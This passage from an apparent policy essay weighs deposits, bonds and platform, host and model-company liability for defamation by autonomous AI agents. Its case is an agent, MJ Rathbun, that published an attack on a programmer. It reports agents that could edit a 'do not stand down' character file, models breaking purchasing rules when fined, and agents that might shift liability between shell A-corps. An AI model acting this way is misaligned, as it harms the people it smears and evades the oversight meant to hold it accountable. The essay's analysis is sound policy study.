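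Smaller deposits can still discourage small, frequent harms. A $50 deposit gives an operator an incentive worth only 75 cents to prevent defamation. But if a project like matplotlib kept $50 for every worthless code submission, an operator whose agent made ten of them a week would lose $500 a week.

### How large the requirement should be

In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005), a minimum asset requirement only keeps out the people with the least to lose, who are the least careful and the most likely to take part when they shouldn't. It does not make anyone more careful. Some requirement is worthwhile if the average person would gain less from the activity than the harm they would do by taking no care. In the running example, this condition is met if people who might run agents value them at less than $2,000 a year on average.

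Shavell also proves that the best asset requirement is always below the full harm. Someone with $95,000 bears nearly all of a $100,000 loss, so they will rarely run an agent that does more harm than good. Excluding them would prevent very little harm and deprive them of an agent that may well be worth having. A deposit ties up money that an asset requirement leaves in use, which is a reason to set the deposit even lower.

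*Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) reaches a different result for care that makes harm smaller instead of less likely. In the earlier example, reading complaints cut the damage from a false post from $100,000 to $30,000. If a regulator set the deposit at $30,000 to match that reduced damage, the deposit alone would not give operators a reason to read complaints, because they needed at least $40,000 at stake.

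Kim and Koh show that it can be best to exclude everyone who falls short of this threshold. In the example, exclusion is best if people with just under $40,000 who choose to run agents value the agents at less than $2,000 a year on average. The best requirement can therefore exceed the harm that careful operators do, but never the harm that careless ones do, which is $100,000 here. This makes the conflict with Shavell smaller than it first appears.

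A regulator could avoid some of this problem by taking the deposit in stages, such as $1,000 for each day a false post stays up after a complaint. Even an operator with a $20,000 deposit would then have a reason to remove the post quickly.

The case for any bond or asset requirement is weaker when an agent deals only with its operator's customers. Shavell (2002), in *Minimum Asset Requirements*, argues that customers bear the losses a poor firm cannot pay for, so they will pay it less or go elsewhere. Wealthier firms then have a reason to show customers their accounts. Shambaugh could not have protected himself this way, because he never chose to deal with MJ Rathbun's operator.

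### Bonds for oil and gas wells in Texas

Some of the best evidence on compulsory bonds comes from the oil industry. When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to seal it with cement so that oil and salt water don't leak into the groundwater. This costs thousands of dollars a well, and a small company can avoid paying by going out of business. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied what happened when Texas made every producer post a bond.

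Texas had required bonds since 1991, but firms with clean records could pay a $100 "Good Guy Fee" instead, and did so in 76% of licence renewals, according to an earlier version of the study in Boomhower (2015), *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*. A law passed in 2001 abolished that option. A firm with up to ten wells could now cover them all with a $25,000 bond, and one with more than a hundred needed $250,000. Firms could deposit their own assets, but 97% of those with bonds used a surety or a bank guarantee. Sureties typically charged safe firms 1–2.5% of the bond a year and could charge risky ones more than 10–15%. At those rates, a $25,000 bond typically cost a safe firm $250–$625 a year and could cost a risky one more than $2,500. Some sureties also demanded collateral.

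Each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal date depended on when the firm had first applied for a licence, which was unrelated to how careful it was. Boomhower could therefore separate the effect of the bonds from the effects of oil prices and other changes. The table uses figures from Boomhower's *Online Appendix*, in which years run from March to February.

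| | Before the bond requirement | After it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of producers: share leaving the industry | 16.5% (2001) | 28.3% (2002) |
| Largest fifth of producers: share leaving the industry | 7.0% (2001) | 7.1% (2002) |
| Unsealed wells left behind by departing firms, per month | about 16 | about 3 |

Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%, and blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well's pressure, fell by about 69%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations fell among small drillers but not large ones, as the theory predicts. The improvement came about partly because the firms with the worst records left. Most of their production passed to larger firms with better records.

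The result for abandoned wells is the most convincing, because the bonds dealt directly with that problem. Boomhower's comparisons for violations and blowouts start in June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before any firm had to post the new bond. Some firms may have prepared early, but some other change may also have affected the results. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, Boomhower estimated that blowouts fell by 51%. A blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars, far more than any of these bonds, so sureties probably reduced blowouts mostly by pricing out bad drillers.

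The bond requirement may also have excluded some careful firms. Supporters of a 2003 Texas bill to soften the rules said that many small producers couldn't get bonds at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization. Bonds haven't ended the problem nationally either. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that American wells with low revenue are especially likely to be transferred to firms with low revenue, and that transferred wells are less likely to be sealed. Operators could sell agents' accounts in the same way, so a deposit should stay with the account when its owner changes.

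Texas licensed every producer and knew where the wells were, and a surety could look up a firm's record before setting its fee. The study is therefore good evidence for surety bonds on operators whose names are known, such as small companies that run agents for clients. It is much weaker evidence for cash deposits from anonymous hobbyists, because hardly any firms in Texas chose to deposit cash.

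### Who decides that a post is defamatory

Software can decide some forfeitures. People who help run Ethereum, a public blockchain, deposit at least 32 units of its currency. If one of them signs two conflicting records, the software takes part of the deposit, because the signatures prove the offence. Software can't decide in the same way whether a blog post about a volunteer programmer is false, because no comparable proof exists.

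A court could decide a claim against a deposit, but the lawsuit would cost the victim much of what the deposit is worth. The system for resolving disputes over web addresses could be a cheaper model. Since 1999, anyone who registers an address ending in .com has had to agree that a private panel can transfer it to a trademark owner. The panel decides from written evidence, usually within about two months, and the World Intellectual Property Organization charges $1,500 for a simple case with one panellist. The company that manages the address carries out the decision, even if the person who registered it never replies.

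If a panel could award deposits for a similar fee, many more victims would bring claims. A victim with a 60% chance of winning $20,000 would expect $12,000, which is well worth a $1,500 fee but not a $40,000 lawsuit. But a web address case depends on a few narrow points, such as whether the name resembles a trademark. A panel deciding whether someone took a bribe may need witnesses it has no power to call. Panels would work best for the kind of false claim that AI models tend to invent, such as a criminal conviction that appears in no court record.

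### False claims against deposits

A $20,000 deposit gives people an incentive to claim falsely that an agent defamed them, and the panel is easier to persuade when the defendant is absent. In 2016 the law professor Eugene Volokh and the lawyer Paul Alan Levy described about 25 suspicious American lawsuits in which the supposed author of an online comment had quickly agreed to a court order against it. An investigator could not find any of these defendants at the addresses in the court papers. The purpose was apparently to get genuine criticism removed from Google's search results. A deposit would add a financial motive that the people behind those cases did not have.

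A dishonest claimant could also provoke an agent into harming them in order to claim the deposit. The agent MJ Rathbun read comments and researched the person it was arguing with, so that person could have planted a false story about themselves and waited for the agent to repeat it.

A panel could discourage false claims by making claimants risk some money too. Suppose a successful claim pays $20,000, and claimants must put up $2,000, which they lose if the panel rejects the claim. A false claim with a 5% chance of success would lose $900 on average, while an honest claim with a 60% chance would still gain $11,200. But some victims don't have $2,000. The panel could instead send operators' forfeited deposits to a charity, which would deter operators just as well but give victims little reason to file claims.

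Operators need a way to defend themselves without giving up their anonymity. They could send evidence through the agent's account, as people do in disputes over web addresses. Taking deposits by mistake would not necessarily make operators less careful. If careful and careless operators were equally likely to lose a deposit this way, being careful would still save them almost as much money as before. But mistakes would make running an agent more expensive, and people with good reasons to use one might stop.

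### Many agents behind one deposit

One deposit should not cover many agents, because an operator can lose it only once. If a single $20,000 deposit covered a hundred agents, reviewing them all would save the operator only about $95 per agent, far less than the $300 each review costs.

Requiring a separate deposit for each agent is difficult because it is hard to say what counts as one agent. Pearson describes an agent as a script that repeatedly calls an AI model. One script can call several models, several scripts can share a model, and any script can start others. A platform could avoid the question by counting accounts or posts. It could, for instance, let an account with a $20,000 deposit publish only about as much as the single agent in the example, and require a larger deposit for more posts.

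The platform should also suspend an account while a claim against it is pending, because once an operator expects to lose the whole deposit, the deposit no longer deters further harmful posts.

### Who can refuse agents without a deposit

Governments have made publishers post money against libel before. In 1819 the British Parliament required publishers of cheap political papers to provide a bond of £300 in London or £200 elsewhere, as security for fines for blasphemous or seditious libel. It later extended the bonds to damages for private libel and abolished them in 1869. France had a similar system, which its government revived in 1848. The priest and journalist Félicité de Lamennais wrote "Silence to the poor!" when he closed his newspaper in response.

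The same objection applies to agents, since a large deposit would exclude not only careless hobbyists but also poor people with something worthwhile to publish. An American law requiring a deposit before anyone could publish through an agent would probably violate the First Amendment. A deposit requirement limited to agents that move money or log in to other people's computers would be easier to defend.

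Private platforms can set their own conditions because the First Amendment restricts only the government. GitHub, for example, could require a deposit from every automated account, but it would lose customers to competitors that didn't, and some operators would pass their agents off as people, as with registration. Pearson suggests that companies renting out computing power should refuse agents without credentials, and that agents should have to post capital to obtain them. Pearson accepts that this would mostly affect agents already inclined to obey the law, but each supplier that joined would make evasion more expensive.

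Some of the technical groundwork exists. ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard from 2025, sets up public registries for agents' identities, feedback from people who have dealt with them, and checks on their work. An agent's registration belongs to a blockchain address, whose owner does not have to give a name. But the standard includes no deposit to compensate strangers an agent harms. It leaves penalties to other systems built on it, and an owner whose agent gets a bad reputation can cheaply register a new one. A deposit would make starting again expensive, but someone would still have to decide when to take it.

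### Agents with no reachable operator

The deposits discussed so far come from a person who wants the money back, but some agents may have no such person behind them. Pearson calls an agent "untethered" if there is no practical way to trace its actions to anyone the law can hold accountable. Its operator may have died, may live in North Korea, or may have released it deliberately. Pearson notes that some platforms already let people create cryptocurrency-funded agents with no activity logs and no off switch.

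Another possibility is to hold the agents themselves liable. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company owned by humans and run by AI that could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Every official act would have to carry a digital certificate unique to the A-corp. The human owner would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could grant limited permissions to others, such as the power to spend $100 but not to borrow.

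Arbel and colleagues argue that an A-corp would respond to liability whether or not its AIs cared about the law. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and they would hold both through the A-corp. A managing AI would therefore take precautions against lawsuits and avoid sharing control with AIs that might waste the money. A-corps that made bad choices would run out of money and disappear, so the survivors would tend to pursue consistent goals and protect their assets.

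This argument is plausible for a competent agent with a long-term plan and plenty of money. But an A-corp with few assets would be as judgment-proof as a hobbyist. One with $1,000 would save only $15 a year by preventing defamation as effectively as review does in the example. A minimum deposit would help, but Pearson points out that an agent with no human behind it would have to earn or borrow that money before it could register. It would already have been operating outside the system by then. It would also lack the identifiable owner that every A-corp must have. A-corps could help courts govern agents whose owners cooperate, but they would do little about agents that nobody can reach.

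A more basic difficulty is making the loss fall on whatever made the decision. Arbel and colleagues give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. Pearson worries that agents could arrange this deliberately by acting through many A-corps, abandoning one that faced a lawsuit, or leaking its certificate so that nobody could tell who had used it. Arbel and colleagues reply that large companies don't split into millions of subsidiaries because it would get in the way of their work. Pearson doubts that splitting up would trouble an agent with no internal operations to disrupt. Taxi owners did split up their companies to avoid liability, and the paperwork would be little burden to an agent.

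### Whether agents respond to the threat of losing money

In 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and run companies. According to Pearson, the historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody could hold such agents accountable, and Milei answered that bankruptcy and confiscation could deter an agent that valued its survival or resources. Pearson calls the essay "an exploratory test" of this idea, but it is a thought experiment with no trials on AI models. It concludes that the threat of losing money might make a mostly well-behaved agent more cautious but would probably not stop a malicious one.

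Experiments on related questions give mixed results. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve AI models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The models had to buy toner cartridges under a rule that the supplier must have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed the rule every time.

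Adding a small penalty made seven of the twelve models obey the rule less often. The instructions now said that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the same amount that breaking the rule would save. Google's Gemini 3 Flash went from obeying every time to 34% of the time. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, where fining parents for collecting their children late led more of them to come late. Breaking the rule also saved money on average, because the saving was certain and the fine was unlikely.

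In another version of the experiment, the instructions said that certified suppliers were not mandatory but that a fine of $7,200 was likely. Four models still chose a certified supplier every time, while Gemini 3 Flash did so only 18% of the time, although the expected fine was much larger than the saving. So a penalty that deters one model may have little effect on another, and an operator can switch models in minutes. The experiment did not include the strongest current models, and the employer would have paid the fine, so the results do not show how an agent would protect its own money.

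In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a study of a simulated society of AI agents, most agents that received a sanction committed another crime, typically within one hour of game time. But one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its profile told it to create conflict, and its written reasoning treated being reported as more conflict, so this is evidence about one agent with bad instructions. It is still relevant because the agent MJ Rathbun had a character file that told it not to stand down, and it could edit that file. Pearson raises the possibility that an agent could rewrite its own instructions to disregard fines.

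If an agent's behaviour depends so heavily on its instructions, telling it to check its facts and not to write about private people would work better than threatening it with a fine. Making the agent care about money could even be harmful, since it might then defame people whenever the benefit exceeded the fine. The threat of a fine is most useful when a human can lose the money, because that person can rewrite the instructions or switch the agent off.

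Taking an untethered agent's money could still stop it, even if it is indifferent to the loss. An agent that rents its server will stop running when it cannot pay the bill. That would prevent further harm but would not deter the first harmful post. It would also leave behind the agents that were best at hiding their money, and Pearson fears that repeated attempts to shut agents down would favour these, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

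## Making platforms, hosts and model companies liable

Even an agent with no reachable operator needs other people's computers to post publicly. One company stores its posts, and another often runs the model that writes them. These companies have known addresses and usually have money, so a victim who can collect nothing from the operator may want to sue them instead. Whether such lawsuits would reduce harm depends on what the companies would do to avoid them.

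### When to make a third party pay

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who did not commit a wrong but might have prevented it, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman argued that this is likely to work only under four conditions:

1. Penalties on the wrongdoers themselves do not deter them enough.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in.
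3. The gatekeeper can reliably prevent the wrong, and wrongdoers cannot just find a more obliging one.
4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect wrongs at a reasonable cost.

Anonymous and penniless operators meet the first condition. The second mostly holds too, because a host loses little when an agent defames a stranger. An abstract on the Technology Liberation Front blog (2012) argues that internet providers already police malicious software informally, without the threat of liability. Unlike a false blog post, though, malicious software also disrupts the providers' own networks. The last two conditions are more doubtful, because an agent can move to another host in minutes and it is expensive to find out whether an accusation is true.

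*Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) uses the example of a shop's delivery driver who injures someone. If the driver is easy to find and can pay, it matters little whether the law makes the driver or the shop liable, because the two can divide the risk in their contract. If the driver has no money, or witnesses saw only the name on the van, the shop has too little reason to be careful unless the law makes it pay.

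Lichtman and Posner find third-party liability most attractive when the third party can control the wrongdoer, or when paying for the harm would lead it to do less of a harmful activity. They add that neither condition is enough by itself. A telephone company could reduce crank calls by monitoring its customers, but the loss of privacy and the blocked legitimate calls would probably do more harm than the crank calls. They also warn courts against excusing companies that deliberately leave themselves unable to control anyone. A host that avoids collecting its customers' names so it can never identify them would be an example.

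### How much a platform should pay

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, analyse a platform that serves both safe and harmful businesses and cannot tell them apart without effort. It can keep the harmful ones out by raising its price, or spend money to find and block them. If the businesses can pay in full for the harm they do, the harmful ones stay away and the platform does not need to be liable.

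The running example fits this model well. Suppose an agent is worth $1,000 a year to its operator, before the $300 cost of review.

| | Careful operator | Careless operator |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain before fees and damages | $700 | $1,000 |
| Expected harm to others | $500 | $2,000 |
| Net benefit to society | $200 | −$1,000 |

If each operator has $30,000 to lose and victims always collect, a careful operator expects to pay $150 a year in damages and a careless one $600. The careful operator would then pay the platform up to $550 for an account, and the careless one up to $400. A platform that charges $550 loses only its careless customers. Even if the platform isn't liable itself, it earns more this way than by charging everyone $400, unless more than about 27% of its potential customers are careless.

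If operators have nothing to lose, a careless one can afford a higher fee than a careful one, so raising the fee drives away careful operators first. This changes when operator liability reaches $20,000, the amount at which review starts to pay for itself. Below that amount, the platform has to find and block careless operators, and it won't do so unless it is liable.

Hua and Spier show that the best level of platform liability can be lower than the harm the operators leave unpaid. In the example, if operators pay nothing, the best amount is $85,000 for each harm of $100,000. The platform charges $700, the most a careful operator will pay. When it blocks a careless operator, it avoids $1,700 in expected damages but loses the $700 fee, so it gains $1,000. Society also gains $1,000, because it avoids $2,000 of expected harm and loses an agent worth $1,000. If the platform had to pay the full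 $100,000, it would gain $1,300 from each careless operator it blocked, more than society gains, and would spend too much looking for them.

They find that liability should generally be lower for shopping sites, whose users can refuse to buy. The higher level of liability is the relevant one for defamation, because its victims are strangers who never agreed to anything. Spier and Van Loo (2025) use similar economics to conclude that the case for giving platforms broad immunity is unsound, partly because many people who misuse platforms cannot pay.

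In this basic model, the platform can charge careful customers as much as an account is worth to them, and it never blocks them by mistake. Real hosts often charge very little, and they sometimes block careful customers by mistake.

### Why a strictly liable host would close harmless accounts

Suppose a host earns $60 a year from each account and must pay for all the harm its customers' agents do. Even an operator who reviews every post costs the host $500 a year in expected damages. The host loses an average of $440 a year on such an account and will close it unless the operator can be charged more, although 995 of every 1,000 such agents will defame nobody that year.

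Raising the price works if the host can tell which operators are careful. If it charged them an extra $500, a careful operator whose agent is worth $1,000 would still be $140 better off after also paying for review and the original $60. An operator whose agent is worth only $600 would leave, and should, because that agent does more harm than good.

If the host can't tell careful customers from careless ones, it has to charge them all the same price, which may drive out the careful ones. When one customer in ten is careless, customers cause an average of $650 of harm each a year, which is less than the $700 a careful operator can afford. When one in five is careless, the average rises to $800 and the careful operators leave. The remaining customers each cause $2,000 of harm and will pay at most $1,000, so the host closes their accounts.

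Agents that mostly benefit other people also pose a problem. An agent that fixes bugs in free software might be worth $400 to its operator and $1,500 to everyone who uses the software. The operator would not pay $500 to keep it running, although society would be better off if they did. Hamdani's *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* similarly objects that internet providers, if held liable, would exclude too many customers because they do not capture the full value of what those customers do.

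Lichtman and Posner reply that many businesses benefit people who don't pay them. Restaurants bring customers to neighbouring shops, but nobody suggests relaxing the health code for that reason. They would keep the liability and offer a tax break or subsidy to customers who would otherwise leave. This is sound economics, but the government would have to decide which agents' blogs deserved a subsidy, and few people would trust it to do that fairly.

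A negligence rule would be a simpler solution. Suppose the host can use the $30-a-year AI check from the discussion of deposits, and that it works as well as human review. Under strict liability, the host would still face $500 of expected damages and would close the account. Under a negligence rule, it would owe nothing as long as it ran the check, so it would spend the $30, keep the account and make $30. The harm would fall as much as if the operator had spent $300. But courts would have to decide how good a check must be, and victims would argue that a better one would have caught the post.

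### Evidence on over-removal

Many countries make a host liable only if it leaves something online after a complaint. The host doesn't have to check everything, but it has a strong reason to remove whatever anyone complains about. In the earlier example, removing a false post quickly prevented $70,000 of harm. If a host risks paying $70,000 to keep a $60 customer, it has a financial reason to remove the post even if the chance that the complaint is justified is only one in a thousand.

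A host that leaves up a defamatory post may have to pay damages, while one that takes down a lawful post usually pays nothing. Perry and Zarsky (2015), in *Who Should Be Liable for Online Anonymous Defamation?*, call this an asymmetry between two kinds of mistake.

The best numbers come from American copyright law, which protects hosts that remove material after a complaint. Perry and Zarsky quote an estimate that over a quarter of such complaints were legally doubtful or concerned no infringement. A larger study, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, drew a sample from more than 108 million requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% of the sampled requests identified material that plainly wasn't the copyrighted work, and 28% had features that cast doubt on their validity.

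A bad complaint does damage only if the host acts on it, and some researchers have sent bad complaints to see whether hosts do. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a text from 1871, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers and then complained about it under an invented name. Seven providers removed it. In India in 2011, Rishabh Dara sent flawed complaints to seven companies, and six removed more than they needed to. These samples are tiny, but the results are what we would expect from the incentives.

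Large platforms can be more selective. A German law that took full effect in 2018 allowed fines of up to €50 million for big social networks that failed to deal properly with complaints about illegal posts. In the first half of that year, YouTube removed about 27% of the roughly 215,000 items people reported under the law, and Facebook removed 21% of 1,704. The figures do not show how many of the removed posts were lawful. The fines were for systematic failures rather than single mistakes, which may have made refusing a complaint safer.

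In 2018 the US Congress made websites liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking. Within days of the Senate vote, Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its entire American personals section, including advertisements from people simply looking for a date. According to the Government Accountability Office, prosecutors had used the law's main new criminal offence once by early 2021.

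### Section 230 and posts by a user's agent

American law protects hosts much more from defamation claims than from copyright claims. In the early 1990s, as Perry and Zarsky recount, a court decided that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a newsletter it did not review. Another court then held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. Companies could therefore reduce their risk by not moderating. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider".

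Section 230 protects a host even if it knows that a post is false. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone anonymously posted advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and complained repeatedly to AOL. The court held that Section 230 protected the company. AOL's records were not good enough to identify the poster, so Zeran received no compensation.

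Section 230 very probably protects a host from liability for a post by a customer's agent. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, argues that a platform's defence is strongest when a user makes something with an outside AI tool and then posts it. The defence probably holds even if a victim objects that no person wrote the agent's post, because the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. The operator fits that definition, and the model company may too. In either case, the host did not create the post.

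A code-hosting site that offered its own AI agents and let them blog would have a much weaker defence than one that only stored what a customer's agent had written. In the *Roommates.com* case, the Ninth Circuit denied Section 230 protection to a website that had made its users answer discriminatory questions, because it had helped to create the unlawful content.

A company can be protected from paying damages and still be sued. Perry and Zarsky cite research in which more than a third of claims survived the Section 230 defence. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses to apply Section 230. The court read the statute as a defence against liability, not an immunity from suit. Masnick (2026) strongly criticises this reading in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*.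 In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the digital rights group EFF, Cope (2026) expects websites to remove more user posts to avoid expensive cases.

That prediction is plausible for small hosts. If an account has a one in a thousand chance each year of leading to a lawsuit that costs $100,000 to defend, it costs the host $100 a year on average, even if the host always wins. That is more than the $60 the account brings in. But judges can still dismiss weak claims early, and the ruling affects only the cases they let proceed.

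### The British and European rules

In England, a website operator's defence to a defamation claim depends partly on whether the victim can identify the person who posted the statement. Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 protects operators who did not post the statement. The victim can defeat this defence by showing that they could not identify the poster, that they sent the operator a notice of complaint, and that the operator failed to follow the official procedure. An operator who acted with malice also loses the defence.

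According to *Guidance on Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 and Regulations* (2014), the website has 48 hours, excluding weekends and holidays, to pass the complaint to the poster, who then has five days to answer. If the poster doesn't answer, the website must remove the statement within another 48 hours under *The Defamation (Operators of Websites) Regulations 2013*. A poster who wants the statement to stay up has to give the website a name and postal address but can refuse to let it share them with the victim. In that case, the victim has to ask a court for the name.

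This works fairly well against unattended agents, because nobody answers the complaint and the post comes down. A whistleblower who stands behind a post can keep it online without immediately revealing their name to the person they accused. However, an agent that handles its operator's email could answer the complaint within seconds and invent a name and address. The website may reject these details only if they are obviously false, and AI models are good at inventing plausible ones.

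The procedure can also leave a statement up for nine days or more, while a post about a public quarrel does most of its damage in the first two or three. If the website follows the rules and removes the post, the operator loses the post but pays nothing, and so has little reason to review the next one.

Section 5 left the older defences for websites and hosts in place, as the media law blog Inforrm (2013) points out. Section 10 of the same Act also bars most claims against anyone other than the author, editor or publisher, unless suing one of those is not reasonably practicable. A British victim of an untraceable operator therefore has some chance of suing an intermediary, unlike an American victim.

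The European Union's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability if it does not know about illegal content, or if it removes the content promptly once it does. A sufficiently precise complaint counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality without detailed legal research. It is often unclear whether a complaint about a false accusation meets that test, because a host can't tell from reading a post whether the person it accuses took a bribe, for example. The Act tries to limit the removal of lawful content by requiring platforms to give reasons, hear appeals and suspend people who often send baseless complaints. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, a term Villanueva considers too vague.

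The Act sets out only when a host is exempt from liability. Whether a host that has lost this exemption must pay depends on national law, and some publishers never had the exemption. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights accepted an award of about €320 against a news website for abusive comments by its readers, although the site had removed them on the day it received the complaint.

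Data protection law may now be a greater risk for European platforms. In *Russmedia* (2025), someone anonymously posted an advertisement falsely offering a Romanian woman's sexual services. The website removed it within an hour, but other sites had already copied it. The EU's Court of Justice held that the website should have looked for sensitive personal data before publication and checked who was posting it, and that the usual protection for hosts did not apply. How far the ruling extends beyond classified advertisements is not yet clear. If it covers blogs and social networks, they will have to know who is behind any agent that writes about a named person's health, politics or sex life.

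### Model companies and makers of agent software

A model company, unlike a host, controls how the model behaves. In the example, 100,000 unreviewed agents do $200 million of harm a year. If training the model not to make unsupported accusations against named people prevented a tenth of that harm, the company would be justified in spending up to $20 million a year on it. No operator could achieve this alone, and the improvement would apply even to agents whose operators never read their output.

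But the company usually can't tell whether a paragraph is going into a novel, a private note or a public attack. If it were strictly liable for every use, it might make its models refuse to discuss real people's misconduct at all, which would be a serious loss to journalists and historians.

According to the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to text that a company's own AI generates. Many plaintiffs are avoiding the question of whether it applies. The law firm Quinn Emanuel finds that suits over conversational AI often rely on other theories, such as negligence and product liability, and that courts are deciding them on those grounds.

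The EU is strengthening product liability for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they were not negligent. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data, but excludes property and data that people use only for their work.

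The list does not include damage to reputation, and the directive's preamble says that purely financial losses and invasions of privacy do not by themselves lead to liability under it. Someone who developed clinical depression after an agent smeared them might be able to sue the software's maker, but would have to prove that the software was defective and had caused the illness. The directive will help people more when a faulty agent erases their family photographs. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal to make it easier to sue over AI on the basis of fault.

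The makers of free agent software, such as OpenClaw, are the least suitable defendants. They have no user accounts to close, and anyone can change the program after downloading it. They also earn nothing from most users, so they could not cover damages by raising the price. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any business, but a firm that builds such software into a product it sells is responsible for that product. Developers can still prevent some harm through default settings. If a program asked for approval before publishing anything about a named person, many hobbyists would leave that setting on.

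### Suits over a company's own chatbot

The best-known AI defamation cases concern companies' own chatbots. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds, which Inforrm describes. First, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the text as fact, since the journalist had seen several warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and soon realised that the accusation was false. Second, Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he had no damages to recover.

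Robby Starbuck's suit against Google has gone further, surviving the company's attempt to have it dismissed. He alleges that Google's AI falsely linked him to sexual assault and to a white supremacist. According to Claims Journal, the Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, called the case "a new frontier for defamation law" but said that ordinary precedents governed this early stage, when a judge asks only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true. The case was still undecided when Calvert wrote about it in September.

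A Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in the AI summaries above its search results. According to Moody (2026), in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, the court treated the summaries as Google's own content because the AI had drawn connections that did not appear in any of the pages it linked to.

None of these cases settles who is liable for a customer's agent. When someone asks Google's chatbot a question, Google runs the model, writes its standing instructions and delivers the answer. When a hobbyist's agent publishes an attack on someone, the operator has written the instructions and chosen where the agent publishes. The model company has only returned text to a program on the operator's computer, and it may be that no human read that text before it appeared on a blog. A court might decide that the model company published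 nothing, or that it should have foreseen what the agent would do with the text.

The reasons OpenAI won also apply poorly to agents. Its warnings reached the only person who read the false claim, but people who read an agent's blog never see the warnings the model company gave its customer. They may also believe what they read, as some commenters on the Rathbun post seem to have done. A model company could therefore not use some of OpenAI's arguments, but it could argue that someone else had decided to publish.

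### Whom Shambaugh could have sued

Apart from the operator, Shambaugh had few promising defendants. The attack appeared on a website that GitHub hosted free of charge.

| Possible defendant | What it could have done | Main obstacle under US law |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Removed the post or closed the account | Section 230, even after a complaint |
| The companies whose models the agent used | Trained the models not to write personal attacks | Showing which model wrote the post, and that the company published it or was negligent |
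| OpenClaw's developers | Made the program ask for approval before publishing | They neither wrote the post nor had any control over the agent |

GitHub was the easiest to find and could have stopped the harm most quickly, but it had the strongest legal protection. The model companies might have been liable, but the operator had switched between several, so Shambaugh would have needed the operator's records or a search of the companies' logs to find out which one to sue.

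Under English law, he could have sent GitHub a notice of complaint, which GitHub would have had to forward, removing the post if nobody answered. Under the EU's rules, a precise complaint proving that particular details were false could have made GitHub liable if it did nothing. Either complaint would probably have got the false statements taken down, but the operator would still not have had to pay.

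### Liability for companies that cannot identify the operator

Perry and Zarsky propose a compromise they call "residual indirect liability". The person who made the statement is solely liable if the victim can reasonably reach them; otherwise the platform is liable. They took the idea partly from the English rule. Their compromise spares platforms from checking every post and gives them a reason to learn who their customers are.

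EU law already uses this approach for goods. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a victim who cannot find a responsible company in the EU can ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month is liable itself. The Digital Services Act also requires online marketplaces to collect traders' names and addresses before letting them sell.

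In the running example, this rule would change the host's decision. Suppose verifying a customer's identity costs $5 a year. A host that verifies the operator and can name it owes nothing, so it keeps the account and earns $55. A host that doesn't verify anyone faces up to $2,000 a year in expected damages from each unreviewed agent. The host will therefore verify its customers or turn agents away, and neither choice requires it to judge any posts.

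If a host can wait for a complaint before seeking the operator's name, and then remove the post if nobody answers, as in England, a careless operator stays anonymous and pays nothing. Deterrence requires making the host liable for the harm already done unless it already has the operator's correct name on file. This is much more demanding, because the host must collect names from everyone who runs an agent, not only from those who attract complaints.

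The rule is harder to apply to model companies. A victim can see which platform a post is on but usually can't tell which model wrote it. It would be unfair to make every model company pay whenever none of them recognised the text, since the operator may have used a self-hosted model. The rule could apply once a victim has shown which company's model wrote the text. It would then give the company a good reason to keep its logs for longer than a month.

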